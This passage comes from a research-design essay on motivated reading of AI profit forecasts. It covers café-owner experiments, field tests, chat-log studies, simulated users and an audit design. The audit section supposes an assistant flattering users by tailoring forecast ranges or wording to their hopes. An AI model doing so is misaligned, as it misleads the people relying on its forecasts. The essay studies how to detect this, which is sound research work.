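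Kovach and colleagues also fitted a variant of Bayes' rule with an extra term for a pull towards one answer regardless of the evidence. The café experiment could use a simplified version for the odds that the profit will be above 30,000 euros:

log odds after = a + b × log odds before + c × role.

Role is 1 for owners and -1 for partners. The number a reflects the assistant's answer, b is how much of their first estimate people keep, and c is the effect of the stake. Researchers would estimate all three separately for each format. If c is 0.5 and a reader without a stake would say 34%, an owner would say about 46% and a partner about 24%. If the hypothesis is right, c should be larger for the bare wide range than for the other formats.

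This version of Bayes' rule fitted the face data worse than the model in which people move part of the way. The rule predicts very small changes for people who are almost certain, but those people changed most when the AI contradicted them. Researchers should therefore check that their conclusion doesn't depend on which model they use.

### Letting people ask again

A test with a fixed answer leaves out much of what people do with an assistant. Another test could keep the same roles but let participants ask follow-up questions for five minutes. Some owners might ask for the median and become more realistic, while others might keep asking until they got a higher figure.

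The assistant may also give owners and partners different answers, so researchers have to record every figure it mentions. Suppose the last range that owners see is centred on 26,000 euros on average, and they expect 30,000. The last range that partners see is centred on 18,000, and they expect 14,000. The two groups' expectations differ by 16,000 euros, of which 8,000 matches the difference between the centres of their ranges.

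The other 8,000 may not all come from selective reading, because the conversations could have contained different arguments as well as different numbers. Researchers could test this by showing the transcripts to new participants randomly assigned to be owners or partners. If an owner's transcript raises both groups' estimates, the bias is in the text. If it raises only the new owners' estimates, the readers are contributing to the bias too.

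### Testing with real money and real plans

An experiment with stakes of a few pounds can't reproduce the motivation of someone who has wanted to open a café for years. In a field test, participants already care about the outcome, and researchers assign only the format of the forecast. For example, a bank could offer loan applicants an assistant that forecasts first-year profits, show half of them a bare range and the other half a range with a central estimate, and record who signs a lease. If about 40% would normally sign, detecting a fall to 35% would take nearly 1,500 applicants per format.

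The formats must describe the same forecast, because more people might sensibly sign after reading a wider one. Even then, a difference in signing would not show that applicants' wishes caused it, because a central estimate also helps people with no strong preference. Researchers could ask applicants beforehand how much they want to go ahead, then check whether the format has a larger effect on the keenest. For ethical reasons, everyone should see the full forecast before committing any money, so researchers would need to record applicants' intentions before showing it.

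Testing the effect in apps for gig drivers would give faster results, because drivers learn within a week what they earned. A new study should ask drivers how likely they think each figure is, which the driver study by Chen and colleagues did not do.

Hart and colleagues want research on uncertainty formats to include officials who manage risks, since they may draw different conclusions than other people do. Such participants are hard to recruit in large numbers. Vivalt and Coville could survey people at development workshops only during breaks, and 162 of the 526 who were eligible took part. A study of officials could probably detect only large effects.

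### What conversation logs can show

Collections of real conversations are much larger than any experiment. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message. When the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% of replies asked for support or disputed the answer. When the AI used uncertain language, users were slightly more likely to check the answer than to challenge it.

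A study of chat logs could find answers that contain a range and check which end users mention next. It would fit the hypothesis if users who had said they hoped for a high figure repeated the upper end more often than those who hoped for a low one. The study could also measure how often assistants give bare ranges, which would help experimenters choose realistic wording.

But Biswas and Lin note that researchers can learn little from logs about what users believe and decide. A user who repeats "60,000" may be quoting it in disbelief. The analysis also left out answers that got no reply, so it would miss an owner who saw the 60,000, closed the window and phoned the landlord. A language model classified the messages. One person checked a sample of those it had labelled as checking or challenging and agreed with about nine in ten labels, but nobody can tell from that sample how many such messages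 the model missed.

### Why simulated users are weak evidence

Using language models to simulate thousands of café owners and partners would be cheap and would probably produce the expected result. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models a range of political and social identities. Models with a political identity were up to 90% more likely to interpret evidence on gun control correctly when the right answer suited that identity. Instructions to avoid bias mostly didn't help.

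A model playing an owner has no savings to lose. It produces text that fits the description of an owner, and its training data includes many descriptions of hopeful people, as well as research on motivated reasoning. If the simulated owners lean towards 60,000 euros, that may only reflect what people have written about such owners. The size of the lean would be even less informative, because the 90% is the largest difference the researchers found, not a typical one.

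Simulating many users can also create false precision. A thousand answers from one model don't vary the way a thousand people do, so the standard error may be tiny even when the estimate is wrong. Simulations are still useful for finding confusing instructions or software faults before real participants arrive.

### Auditing the assistant

Simulated users are suitable for testing how the assistant behaves. An audit would ask it the same question about the café in three versions with identical facts. The first adds, "I'm hoping the profit will be high," the second adds, "I'm hoping the profit will be low," and the third mentions no hope.

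The assistant could have a good reason to adjust its forecast to some users' wishes. An owner who is eager to succeed may work harder, so a slightly higher forecast for her would not necessarily be flattery. To rule this out, the user can ask about a stranger's café and say they have bet a friend that its profit will be high, or that it will be low. The bet gives the user a stake in the profit but does not affect it.

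Each question should start a new conversation with the assistant's memory switched off, and the researchers should record the model version and the date. For each answer, they should record both ends of the range, any central estimate, the order of the figures and any warnings. They should also record how the assistant describes the range, because it could give everyone the same range but call it "promising" to one user and "risky" to another.

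The audit needs many repetitions because assistants don't always give the same answer. If the centre of the range varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 10,000 euros, detecting a difference of 2,000 euros takes about 392 conversations per version. The conversations should cover many questions, since an assistant might flatter people about cafés but not about medical risks.

### Results that would count against the hypothesis

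Before collecting data, researchers should publish their predictions and the smallest gap they would consider important. A non-significant result alone doesn't show that there is no effect. With 784 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.05 for a gap and 0.07 for a change in the gap. So an estimated gap of 0.02 would rule out a true gap of 0.10, but an estimate of 0.06 would not.

| Result | What it would suggest |
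| --- | --- |
| Owners and partners give nearly the same estimates after the bare wide range | Stakes of this size don't cause selective reading |
| The gap in euros is no larger with the wide range than with the narrow one | Extra width doesn't allow more wishful reading |
| A central estimate or a threshold probability leaves the gap unchanged | Missing information isn't what allows the bias |
| Owners and partners agree on what the assistant meant but not on what they believe | People disagree with the forecast rather than misread it |
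| The gap is just as large when people learn their role after reading | The stake affects what people do with the answer later |
| Owners expect lower profits than partners do | People guard against disappointment |
| Beliefs differ but choices don't | The bias is too small to affect this decision |

Some of these results would contradict only part of the hypothesis. For example, if the gap were 4,000 euros with both ranges, people would still be reading selectively, but a narrower range would not help. If a laboratory experiment found no gap, a field test would still be worthwhile, because people may read a forecast less calmly when they could lose their flat than when they could lose £12.
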